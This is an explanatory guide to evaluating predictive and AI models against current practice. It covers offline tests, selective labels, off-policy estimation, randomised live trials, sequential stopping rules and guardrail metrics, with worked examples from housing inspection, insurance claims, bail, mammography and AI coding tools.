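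Step 4 uses precision at 300, not overall accuracy. If about 880 of the city's 20,000 buildings are dangerous, a model that calls every building safe is 96% accurate but doesn't help an inspector find any of the dangerous ones. It's also worth reporting precision at 250 and 350, since the budget may change and the method with higher precision at 250 can have lower precision at 350.

The analysts need the final period because the best of several versions scores well partly by luck. The period should cover every season if the records go back far enough. If the analysts adjust the model after seeing the result, they need a new untouched period to score it again.

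### Comparing both methods on the same cases

The travel insurer can make a cleaner comparison than the housing department, because a reviewer can reopen any old claim and work out whether the company should have paid. Suppose reviewers do this for 1,000 claims without seeing the earlier answers. In this test the model must answer "pay" or "refuse" every time, although in use it would pass doubtful claims to an assessor.

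| | Assessors right | Assessors wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 860 | 50 |
| Model wrong | 30 | 60 |

The model is right on 91% of claims and the assessors on 89%, a gain of 2 points. That gain comes entirely from the 80 claims on which only one of them was right. The standard error of the difference is

√(50 + 30 − (50 − 30)²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. An analyst who treated the two accuracy figures as coming from separate samples, each about 90% accurate, would calculate √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 1.3 points. The interval would then run from −0.6 to 4.6, which no longer excludes zero.

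Pairing helps because a difficult claim tends to be difficult for everyone. In general,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

so the difference becomes more certain when the two scores rise and fall together. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, give a striking example. In 10,000 simulated trials, comparing the averages of two separate live groups picked the worse algorithm 27.49% of the time. Estimating both algorithms from one shared set of past data picked it only 9.05% of the time, although each estimate on its own was noisier. The simulated log recorded how likely each past action had been, which few organisations know about their own decisions.

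Pairing also reduces the number of cases a test needs. In the formula for a non-inferiority test, the share of cases on which only one method is right replaces 2p(1 − p). If that share is 8%, a test with a 3-point margin needs about 700 claims, each decided by both methods, compared with 1,570 in each of two separate groups.

Two good models disagree less often than people expect. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides about the travel agency Booking.com, imagines an old model that is right 80% of the time. A new one corrects half of its errors and makes new errors on 5% of cases, so the two differ on only 15%. *Learning to Match* (2018), from Booking.com, says that in practice the overlap is often even greater. The insurer should have somebody read all 80 disputed claims, which would take a few days. Thirty errors would be harder to accept if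 they were all refusals of customers who claimed by telephone than if they were scattered.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

The housing department can't reopen old cases in this way, because if no inspector visited a building last winter, nobody knows what an inspector would have found there. This is the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes were recorded.

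The usual example is bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through. A court can see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the defendant is released, and release depends on the judge's decision and on whether the defendant can pay. Medicine has the same problem when only some patients get the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the medical version to a 1983 paper and cites more recent evidence that scoring a model only on patients with recorded outcomes can give a badly wrong estimate of its performance on everyone else.

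Suppose the model's 300 picks for a past quarter include 120 buildings that the inspector also chose, and 48 of those had serious violations. That is 40%, compared with 30% for the inspector's whole list, but it can't be taken as the model's precision because it covers only the picks that the inspector also judged dangerous. Anywhere from none to all of the other 180 could have had serious violations. The model's list would therefore have included between 48 and 228 buildings with serious violations, compared with 90 on the inspector's.

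The department can narrow these bounds with assumptions. If random visits show that 4% of unlisted buildings have serious violations, it's reasonable to assume that the model's picks have them at least as often. The department might also assume that the 180 buildings are no more dangerous on average than the 120 the inspector chose. Together, these assumptions narrow the range to between 55 and 120. To match the inspector, the model needs violations in 42 of the 180, or 23%, and people who know the buildings can judge whether that is plausible. The assumption behind the upper limit is shakier, because it fails if the model is good at finding dangerous buildings whose tenants never complain, which is one of the main reasons to want a model.

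*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out the stronger conditions needed to get a single figure. Among cases that look the same in the records, the decision to check must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of being checked. An inspector who chooses cases partly from memory breaks the first condition, because the memory isn't in the records. An inspector who never visits certain streets breaks the second.

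Random assignment can make past cases more informative. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with bail judges. It shows that when chance decides whether a judge sees an algorithm's advice, researchers can estimate the difference in error rates between judges with and without the advice, even though neither error rate is known.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Without advice | With advice |
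|---|---|---|
| Released and reoffended | 140 | 110 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 560 | 540 |
| Detained | 300 | 350 |

A judge can err by releasing somewho reoffends or by detaining someone who wouldn't have. Let G be the unknown number of defendants per 1,000 who would not reoffend if released. G is about the same in both groups because defendants were assigned at random. Judges released 560 of these G defendants without advice and 540 with it, so wrong detentions rose from G − 560 to G − 540, an increase of 20. Advice also prevented 30 wrong releases, so it reduced total errors by 10 per 1,000, whatever G is.

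This works only if the advice affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. It also can't give an exact figure for the algorithm acting alone, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges detained whether or not they saw the advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive bounds for that comparison.

Even without a randomised trial, analysts can use differences between decision-makers to compare a model with current practice, provided that cases reach the decision-makers more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, while a strict judge releases 600 of 1,000, and 90 of those 600 reoffend. Analysts can have the algorithm choose 200 of the lenient judge's 800 to detain, then count how many of the remaining 600 reoffended, since their outcomes are all on file. If 75 did, the algorithm has beaten the strict judge at the same release rate.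 The comparison can't show how the algorithm would do with defendants the lenient judge detained.

The problem remains when a model replaces people. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses decision-makers who see outcomes only for cases that their current model scored above a cut-off. Such a lender would test its next model only on borrowers the current one accepted.

### Estimating a new policy from logged decisions

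Off-policy evaluation estimates what a new policy would have achieved from a log of decisions made under an old one. The log has to contain each case, the action taken, the probability of choosing that action at the time, and the outcome.

Suppose the housing department responds to each minor complaint with either a visit or a phone call, and has used a lottery to choose the 20% that get a visit. Out of 1,000 complaints, landlords made repairs after 120 of the 200 visits and 320 of the 800 calls, or 44% of the time overall. The department wants to know what would happen if half of the complaints got a visit.

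Inverse propensity scoring multiplies each logged outcome by the probability of its action under the new policy, divided by the probability under the old one:

estimate = (1/n) Σ r × π(a|x)/π₀(a|x),

where r is the outcome, and π(a|x) and π₀(a|x) are the probabilities of action a in case x under the new and old policies. Each visit gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each call 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The estimate is (2.5 × 120 + 0.625 × 320)/1,000, or 50%.

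The estimate becomes unstable when the new policy favours an action that the old one rarely took. If the lottery had sent inspectors to only 1% of complaints, the result would depend on about ten visits, each with a weight of 50, and if it had sent none, an estimate would be impossible.

Konishi and colleagues describe two common alternatives. The direct method uses a fitted model of outcomes to predict the result of each action. Its estimates vary less, but they are wrong if the model is wrong. The doubly robust method starts from those predictions and uses the weights only to correct their errors on logged cases. Its estimates are right on average if either the probabilities or the outcome model is correct.

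An analyst who compares hundreds of policies and picks the one with the highest estimate will often choose one whose score depends on a few heavily weighted cases. Safe policy improvement deals with this by adopting a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its result is above the baseline. In 2015 Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh published an algorithm that returns no policy if none passes this test. In 2019 Romain Laroche and colleagues published a method that departs from the baseline only where the log holds enough cases.

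In the complaints example, the estimated gain is 6 points, with a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 9.5, so the new policy passes. With 100 complaints in the same proportions, the interval would run from about −5 to 17, and the department would keep its current policy. This caution means that some better policies fail for lack of data. That is acceptable when a bad policy could hurt people, but less so when the baseline is hardly better than doing nothing.

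None of these methods works on the inspector's old lists, because nobody knows the probability that a given building would have been on them. But if the department starts choosing 30 of its 300 buildings each quarter by a lottery with known probabilities, its analysts will have a small but usable log for the next decision.

### How well past results predict live ones

Engineers call a test on past data "offline". Booking.com published the best-known warning about such tests in 2019, when Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez described about 150 models. For 23 classification and ranking models, they compared each new version's offline improvement with its effect on a business measure, such as bookings, in a randomised live test. Data Science Central's *Surprise* gives the correlation as −0.1.

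With 23 comparisons, the result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3, so it rules out only a strong relationship. The new versions were also being compared with models that had already proved valuable. An offline test might be poor at ranking small improvements to a good model but still be good at detecting a useless one.

Bernardi and his colleagues suggest several explanations. Sometimes there was no more business to gain, or the old and new models agreed so often that few customers saw any difference. Some very accurate predictions unsettled people. One model learned to recommend hotels almost identical to the one a customer was looking at, which drew clicks but left customers with too many similar options and reduced bookings. Offline scores also usually ignore speed. According to *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of the paper,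 making Booking.com's pages about 30% slower reduced its conversion rate, the share of visitors who book, by about 0.5% in relative terms.

Offline metrics did much better at Amazon. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of product-search models by mixing each pair's results for real shoppers and counting purchases. For the 101 pairs with a clear live winner, the best offline metrics picked that winner 97% of the time. These metrics counted a product as relevant if a shopper had bought it. When the researchers used an estimated probability of purchase instead, agreement fell to between 66% and 78%. The probability-based metrics were slightly better at finding statistically significant differences between models, so a metric can reliably detect differences between models and still rank them in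 the wrong order.

Metrics calculated on the top 10 products also tended to agree with purchases better than those calculated on the top 20, which supports scoring only the part of a list that people will act on.

An offline score that predicts one live result may mislead about another. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports a two-week test in 2024 in which the German retailer OTTO divided its customers among five versions of a recommender. Versions with higher recall (the share of relevant products that appear among the top 20) got more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks led to purchases. Total sales still rose. A manager focused on clicks would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one focused on the purchase rate.

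An organisation that has run many live tests can learn how its offline scores relate to live results. Airbnb's engineers wrote in *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) that an offline gain of 0.3% was enough to expect a significant rise in bookings. Li, Nath and colleagues used a more formal method at Meta, described in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026). They trained a classifier to predict whether someone would return to a chatbot within six hours, scored each candidate model's replies to a fixed set of 4,832 conversations, and used earlier experiments to convert the scores into predicted changes in engagement.

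Li and colleagues then froze the conversion and tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of real changes it detected, was 81.1%, and it never predicted a change in the wrong direction. The raw classifier score had an F1 of 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times. Agreement was weaker when the candidate and the existing model were similar in capability, which is when a team most needs help. The researchers use the score to decide which candidates to test live, and still rely on live experiments to decide what to launch.

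In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) scored 20 versions of a code-suggestion model on five offline benchmarks and in live experiments. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no correlation between benchmark scores and live results was statistically significant. However, with at most ten versions in each of two phases, only a very strong correlation would have reached significance. Users tended to dismiss more suggestions from the versions that scored higher on one of the benchmarks. The most promising benchmark used records of suggestions that people had accepted or rejected.

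Gong and colleagues still found a list of 19 known failures useful for screening out bad versions. They also cut dismissals by 22.4% without changing the model, by stopping the editor from showing an ignored suggestion again. An offline test of the model alone can't detect an effect like that.

### Extra problems with language models

A split by date is harder to enforce on a language model because somebody else chose its training data. A model trained on text up to early 2026 may have read the court ruling or news report that settles a case from 2025. It may also have read the test itself. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored clearly worse on the new problems, although the leading models scored about the same. The safest test cases are private or closed after the model's training data ends. The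 insurer's claim files are suitable as long as nobody has used them to adjust the model.

Free-text answers are slow to mark, so many teams have another model grade them, which can work well. *SAGE* (2026) describes a fall in the quality of a job-search service. A measure of poor results rose by 40% in a week, while the closest measure based on users' behaviour hardly moved.

A grader that favours one side can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose staff are right 85% of the time and a model 80%, and the grader accepts every right answer. Suppose it also accepts 10% of the staff's wrong answers and 40% of the model's, because the model writes more fluently. The staff will then score 86.5% and the model 88%. People should mark a random sample from both sides without knowing which side wrote each answer, and the analysts should compare the grader's error rates on the two sides.

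They also need separate cases for adjusting the grader and for the final test. Gong and colleagues revised their grader's instructions over 24 rounds to match users' reactions, then used the same examples in their offline evaluation. They acknowledge that those results may not be independent of the grader.

Language models can also give different answers to the same case on different runs. Running each of 1,000 cases five times makes the estimate of accuracy more precise, but not as precise as running 5,000 different cases would. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a third of the variance comes from differences between runs on the same case. The standard error is 0.95 percentage points with one run per case and 0.81 with five. Treating the runs as 5,000 separate cases would give 0.42, which is far too small.

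If the organisation will use one answer per case, the fair score is the average over the five runs, not the best of them. The share of cases the model gets right on all five runs is also worth reporting, because a claims office has to explain why identical claims got different answers. Analysts should record the exact model version, instructions and settings, since a supplier's update can make the test out of date.

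### What past cases can decide

If a model can't beat "visit the buildings with the most complaints" over four seasons of old records, the department has little reason to expect it to do so next spring. Before rejecting the model, the department should check that missing outcomes couldn't explain the loss. Suppose the inspector visited 200 of the 300 buildings picked by an old risk score, and 44 of them had serious violations. Even if the other 100 had serious violations at the same rate, the score's list would have included only 66 such buildings, well short of the inspector's 90, so the department can drop the score without any live inspections.

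A win on past cases is weaker evidence, because the director can't tell from the records whether inspectors will follow the new list, landlords will adapt to it, or next year will resemble the last two. The analysts' model, with a range of 55 to 120, hasn't yet beaten current practice on past cases. Past data can justify rejecting a candidate more easily than adopting one, so the director should use it mainly to decide which candidates to test with some of the department's 300 inspections a quarter.

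## Comparing the model with current practice in live use

An organisation can learn things from live tests that it can't learn from old records, but a bad model in live use can leave tenants in dangerous buildings. The organisation can limit the harm by starting with a test in which nobody acts on the model's output, then letting the model affect more cases as the evidence improves.

### A silent parallel run

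In a silent run, the model scores cases as they arrive, while staff decide them as usual without seeing the scores. The travel insurer could run its model on every new claim for a month. Reviewers could then compare the model's answers with the assessors' on the same claims.

Silent runs are useful for exposing problems with data. Suppose the analysts built the model on closed files, which always contain the airline's delay report. In live work the report often arrives three days after the claim, so the model has to answer without it. The insurer also learns from a silent run how many claims the model would pass to an assessor, which limits the time the model can save.

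The insurer pays for computing and reviewers' hours and waits a month, but no customer is worse off. The housing department would learn less, because a list that nobody acts on leads to no inspections. It could seal the model's list until the end of the quarter and count how many of the inspector's finds were on it, but it still wouldn't know what the inspector would have found in the buildings that only the model picked.

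The main weakness of a silent run is that it tests the model alone, but the candidate also includes the people who will act on the model's output. Suppose the model wrongly recommends payment on 8% of claims, while assessors now wrongly pay 6%. If the assessors who confirm payments catch half of the model's errors, the office will wrongly pay 4%. If they come to trust the model and stop opening the files, the office will wrongly pay 8%. The silent run would give the same result in both cases. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) report from their own studies of safety-critical work that access to AI can make people perform much worse.

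### A small release with a stop rule

The insurer could next let two of its 24 assessors use the model on 200 claims. Before they start, the head of claims writes down what would end the release, who can end it, and how the office would go back to the old procedure the same day.

At the current rate of 6%, about 12 of the 200 claims would be paid wrongly. Suppose the office stops the release if the number of wrong payments reaches 20.

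| True rate of wrong payments with the model | Chance that the rule stops the release |
|---|---|
| 6%, as now | 2% |
| 8% | 18% |
| 12% | 84% |

The rule will probably catch a model that doubles the error rate, but it will usually miss one that adds 2 percentage points. The office can check the total every day without changing these odds, because a running count of errors never goes down. The office needs reviewers who check claims within days, since a stop rule based on customers' complaints might not take effect until months later.

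A release with no observed failures does little to rule out rare ones. If a type of failure never occurs in 200 claims, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 60 claims a month across the office.

A small release can also make the model look better than it is. Managers tend to start with keen volunteers and simple cases, and everyone pays close attention for the first few weeks. The model can also look worse than it is while staff are still learning the software. Comparing the two assessors with their colleagues, or with their own results from last month, mixes the model's effect with these differences. The insurer should use the release to look for serious failures and use a randomised test to compare the model with current practice.

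### Random assignment of cases

The insurer can assign each claim to the model or to current practice using a random number. The two groups of claims will then differ only by chance in every other respect, including things nobody recorded.

The housing department can't assign buildings to the two methods in this way, because each method has to choose its own buildings. It can randomise the visits instead. Suppose the two lists share 120 buildings, and each has another 180 of its own. Inspectors visit all 120 shared buildings, which don't help distinguish the methods, and 90 drawn at random from each set of 180. If 21 of the inspector's 90 and 28 of the model's 90 have serious violations, the full sets would have about 42 and 56, so the model's list would have about 14 more. The standard error of that difference is about 12. Two separate samples of 300 buildings would give roughly the same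 precision but take 600 visits instead of 300.

The analysts should compare all the claims assigned to the model, including those where an assessor overruled it, with all the claims assigned to current practice. Assessors will mostly overrule the model on difficult claims, so leaving out the overruled claims would give the model's group an easier set.

A randomised test takes more work than a small release because the office has to run two procedures side by side. It also means that about half of the cases get whichever method turns out to be worse. The result can be wrong if the groups affect each other. Suppose the model saves time on half of the claims, and assessors use that time to clear the whole queue. The median wait falls from 9 days to 6 in both groups, so the comparison shows no benefit. If assessors instead deal with the model's claims first, the wait gets shorter for those claims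 and longer for the others, so the comparison shows a benefit even if the average wait hasn't changed.

### What a higher detection rate meant in breast screening

The Swedish mammography trial by Gommers and colleagues assigned individual women at random. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had the usual reading by two radiologists. Lund University explains that the AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

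Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear (the specificity). The main outcome, the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, was 12% lower with AI. This result met the non-inferiority margin, but the reduction could have been due to chance.

The AI looks better on detection rates than on the main outcome. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. But they imply 82 cancers between screenings with AI and 93 without, a difference of only 11. In all, doctors found about 420 cancers with AI and 355 without, although random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number. Some of the extra 65 were probably early cancers that would have come to light after the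 follow-up ended. Others may never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them led to treatment the women didn't need.

A test on stored scans can measure how many known cancers the software marks. To decide whether to use the software, the hospital also needs to know what radiologists do with the marks, and whether one radiologist with AI misses cancers that a second would have caught. The trial tested the whole procedure, so it answered these questions together, but it can't show how much of the result came from the marks and how much from the sorting.

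The study took almost five years, from the start of recruitment in April 2021 to the publication of results in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) notes that the software was version 1.7.0 of Transpara. A hospital that buys a newer version has to either assume that it is at least as good or check.

### Why risk scores didn't improve bail decisions

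In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing either releases an arrested person on a signature or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about the person's age and record to score the risks of missing court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. A trial in the county randomised whether the judge saw the assessment. It covered cases assessed between June 2017 and December 2019 (MDRC, 2023).

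In September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues published their analysis of 1,891 first-arrest cases. The table is based on the counts in their earlier preprint.

| | Judge without the assessment | Judge with the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the formula | 69.9% | 75.5% |

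Judges who saw the assessment agreed with it somewhat more often, so they didn't ignore it. But they required cash bail about as often as before, and their combined rate of wrong releases and unnecessary cash bail didn't change.

The researchers also estimated how the formula would have done alone. It would have required cash bail unnecessarily much more often than the judges did, while the difference in releases followed by a new arrest wasn't significant. The judges were clearly better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, it's unclear which was better, though the formula wasn't clearly better at any weight the researchers tried.

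Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judges in the same comparison. This is weak evidence about current language models. Llama 3 was also given only the facts that go into the assessment, while the judges had the whole hearing.

Measuring the formula's accuracy would not have predicted any of this. A score can be a fairly good predictor and still be useless to a judge who already knows the defendant's record. It helps only if it improves more decisions than it worsens.

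The trial randomised cases, so the same judge decided some with the assessment and some without it. After a few months, the judge might have begun to apply the formula from memory, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the effect. This problem is common in trials that randomise cases, and the researchers used only first arrests partly to reduce it.

They also present these results as an illustration of their method, because their interim data covered about 40% of the cases in the trial. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reached the county in January 2024. The county had decided years earlier to give judges the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, as *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt,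 2019) announced. An organisation that pays for a trial should decide in advance what it will do after the last case, while it waits for the results.

### Measured and perceived speed with AI coding tools

Asking staff whether a tool helps them is much cheaper than a trial, but their answers can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 programmers, run for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The programmers had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

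The programmers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

Listing the tasks before the draw was important. Other studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase without getting more work done. The forecasts were useful too, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and simply comparing averages would have shown a slowdown of 34%.

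High scores on coding benchmarks had suggested the opposite result. But the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. METR also had early evidence that AI working alone could often write the core of a solution while leaving out the tests and documentation that these projects require. Such a solution would pass a benchmark that checks only whether the code works.

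The tools dated from February to June 2025 and were mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Coding tools have changed a lot since then. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
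| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse. Any organisation that waits until its staff depend on a tool before testing it will have the same trouble.

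METR has tried two cheaper methods. In one, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with a coding agent and estimate how long the tasks would have taken without it. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. In the other, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Both methods rely on guesses about how the work would have gone without AI, and the programmers in the 2025 trial guessed wrong about this.

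METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) avoids the problem of refusals by giving everyone the same task and an AI model. The study randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. For many organisations that comparison no longer matters, because they already use an AI model and are deciding whether to replace it with a newer one.

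### Random assignment of teams or sites

METR has also considered randomising developers, so that each uses AI for all tasks or for none. They then can't hold back particular tasks, but they have more reason to refuse to take part, and the results are less precise. Randomising by person, team or office is still the best design when staff learn from the model, share a queue or pass work to each other.

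A test of single tasks can miss a tool's effects on the rest of a firm's work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive, but the firms' output of software didn't rise to match. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks each change. Reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes. METR's 2025 trial counted only the programmers' own hours, so it would have missed any extra work for reviewers. Chen and Stratton's study wasn't randomised, and firms that adopted AI early may differ from the rest in other ways. A trial that randomly assigned whole teams could measure the same effect.

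The price of assigning groups is a much larger test, because cases handled by the same person tend to have similar results. With m cases per group, the required number of cases grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. Suppose the insurer assigns its 24 assessors at random, 12 to work with the model and 12 without. If their true accuracy typically varies by about 4 points around 90%, ρ is about 0.02. The planned test has 3,140 claims, or about 131 per assessor, so the factor is 3.6, and the claims provide only as much information as 870 independent ones. Running the test for longer helps less and less. However many claims they handle, 24 assessors can never provide more information than 24/ρ, or 1,200, independent claims.

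The insurer can recover some of this precision by measuring every assessor's accuracy beforehand and comparing the changes. It could also pair assessors with similar records and toss a coin to decide which of each pair gets the model. Neither method is enough for an organisation with only two offices, because if one office gets the model and the other doesn't, any difference might come from their managers.

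Assigning claims is still the better plan for the insurer, as long as it watches for spillover. If assessors become more accurate on the claims they handle without the model, they may be learning from it, in which case the trial will understate the model's benefit.

### Looking at results before the end

Checking a live trial's results every week and stopping as soon as the difference becomes significant makes false positives much more common. When two methods are equally good, the observed difference still varies around zero by chance and is sometimes large enough to look significant. This happens 5% of the time with a single test at the end, but more often with repeated tests because each one is another chance for it to happen. A team that stops at the first significant result never sees the difference shrink again.

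Peter Armitage and colleagues worked out the size of the problem in 1969. The table applies their figures to five evenly spaced looks at the insurer's 3,140 claims.

| Claims so far | Chance of a false positive by now, using 1.96 standard errors each time | Standard errors required by the O'Brien–Fleming rule |
|---|---|---|
| 628 | 5% | 4.56 |
| 1,256 | 8% | 3.23 |
| 1,884 | 11% | 2.63 |
| 2,512 | 13% | 2.28 |
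| 3,140 | 14% | 2.04 |

Sequential methods allow early stopping by requiring stronger evidence at each look, so that the total risk stays at 5%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 rule, shown in the last column, makes it very hard to stop early, hardly changes the final test, and increases the maximum number of claims by only about 3%. Stuart Pocock's 1977 rule requires 2.41 standard errors at every look. It allows a trial to stop sooner but increases the maximum number of claims by about 23%. Both rules fix the number of looks in advance. Later methods let a team look whenever it likes, but their confidence intervals are wider.

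A trial that stops early for success usually overestimates the benefit. After 1,256 claims, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.7 points, so the O'Brien–Fleming rule stops the trial only if the model is at least 5.5 points ahead. If its true advantage is 2 points, the measured gain in every trial that stops there will be more than twice the real one. Stopping early can also limit the test to one season, which would be a serious flaw in a housing trial that ended before winter.

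The insurer can check for harm every day with a low threshold, because a rule that can only end the trial against the model never makes a false approval more likely. It does make the insurer more likely to abandon a good model after a run of bad luck. Checking how many claims have come in is also safe, as long as nobody compares the groups. Spotify engineers put this distinction between safe and unsafe checks into the title of a 2024 post, "It's Not IF You Peek, It's WHAT You Peek at".

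### Combining several live metrics

Most live trials measure several things, so the organisation needs to decide in advance how the results combine into one decision. *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music-streaming company Spotify does this. Spotify releases a change if it is significantly better on at least one success metric and significantly non-inferior on every guardrail metric. A guardrail metric is one that must not get worse by more than a set margin.

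Success metrics need a correction for multiple tests, but guardrails don't. If each test has a 5% risk of a false positive, a useless change tested on three independent success metrics has a 14% chance of at least one. Dividing the 5% by three brings that chance just below 5%. Guardrails need no such correction because a change has to pass all of them. A change that does unacceptable harm on one guardrail has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and extra guardrails can only make approval less likely.

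Guardrails make it harder for a good change to pass. Suppose there is one success metric and four guardrails, and a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, it will pass all five only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires a pass rate of about 96% on each test, which takes about 75% more cases. An organisation that keeps adding guardrails without enlarging its trial will reject most of the improvements it tests.

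Some teams avoid this by checking only that no guardrail got significantly worse. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* distinguishes this check from a non-inferiority test. The weaker check is easier to pass with a small, noisy trial. If the insurer tested only 50 claims per group and the model was 8 points less accurate, the drop wouldn't be statistically significant, and the model would pass.

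Guardrails often change the decision. Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* reports that the company rolls back 42% of its experiments after a guardrail metric gets worse.

Requiring success on "at least one" metric suits a company that tests many small changes, any of which might help in several ways. The insurer wants its model for one purpose, so it should require the saving of 19 minutes per claim and treat accuracy as the guardrail. Its planned 1,570 claims per group are enough if the true saving is well above 19 minutes, because the model will then almost always pass the time test. If the true saving is so close to 19 minutes that a good model has only an 80% chance of passing the time test, as it does for the accuracy test, it will pass both just 64% of the time. To bring the overall chance back to about 80%, the office would need about 2,100 claims per group for the accuracy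 test and a similar increase for the time test.

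## Deciding when the evidence is incomplete

Even a well-run trial can favour the candidate without proving it better. Suppose a tax office checks 100,000 refund claims a year and has tested a model that does part of the work. The estimated saving is €3 a claim, with a 95% interval from −€1 to €7. Switching would cost €100,000, and the office will replace its whole computer system in a year, so the savings would have to cover that cost by then. Three reasonable rules give different answers about whether to switch.

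| Rule | Question | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority test | Does the whole interval lie above zero? | Keep current practice |
| Expected value | Is the average net gain positive? | Adopt, for an expected €200,000 |
| Robust satisficing | Which option still gives an acceptable result under the widest range of error? | Depends on what result the office needs |

Under the third rule, an office that only needs to avoid extra costs keeps current practice, which has none. An office that must cut its costs by €50,000 this year adopts the model, because current practice is certain to miss that target, while the model meets it if the true saving is at least €1.50 a claim. (A non-inferiority test with a margin of €2 would also pass the model, but only as not much worse.)

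### What the decision and further testing are worth

The office can work out the expected value, and how much it should pay for more evidence, in six steps.

1. Spread the switching cost over the year's claims. €100,000 over 100,000 claims is €1 each, so the model breaks even at a saving of €1.
2. Calculate the expected net gain: (€3 − €1) × 100,000 = €200,000.
3. Recover the standard error from the interval. The interval extends €4 either side of the estimate, and that is 1.96 standard errors, so one standard error is €2.04.
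4. Find the chance that adopting would lose money. Suppose the office starts with a flat prior, meaning that before the trial it thought every possible saving equally plausible. Its beliefs afterwards follow a normal curve centred on €3 with a standard deviation of €2.04. Break-even is 0.98 standard deviations below the centre, and 16.4% of the curve lies below that.
5. Find the average loss in those cases, which is about €108,000.
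6. Multiply the two: 16.4% × €108,000 ≈ €18,000.

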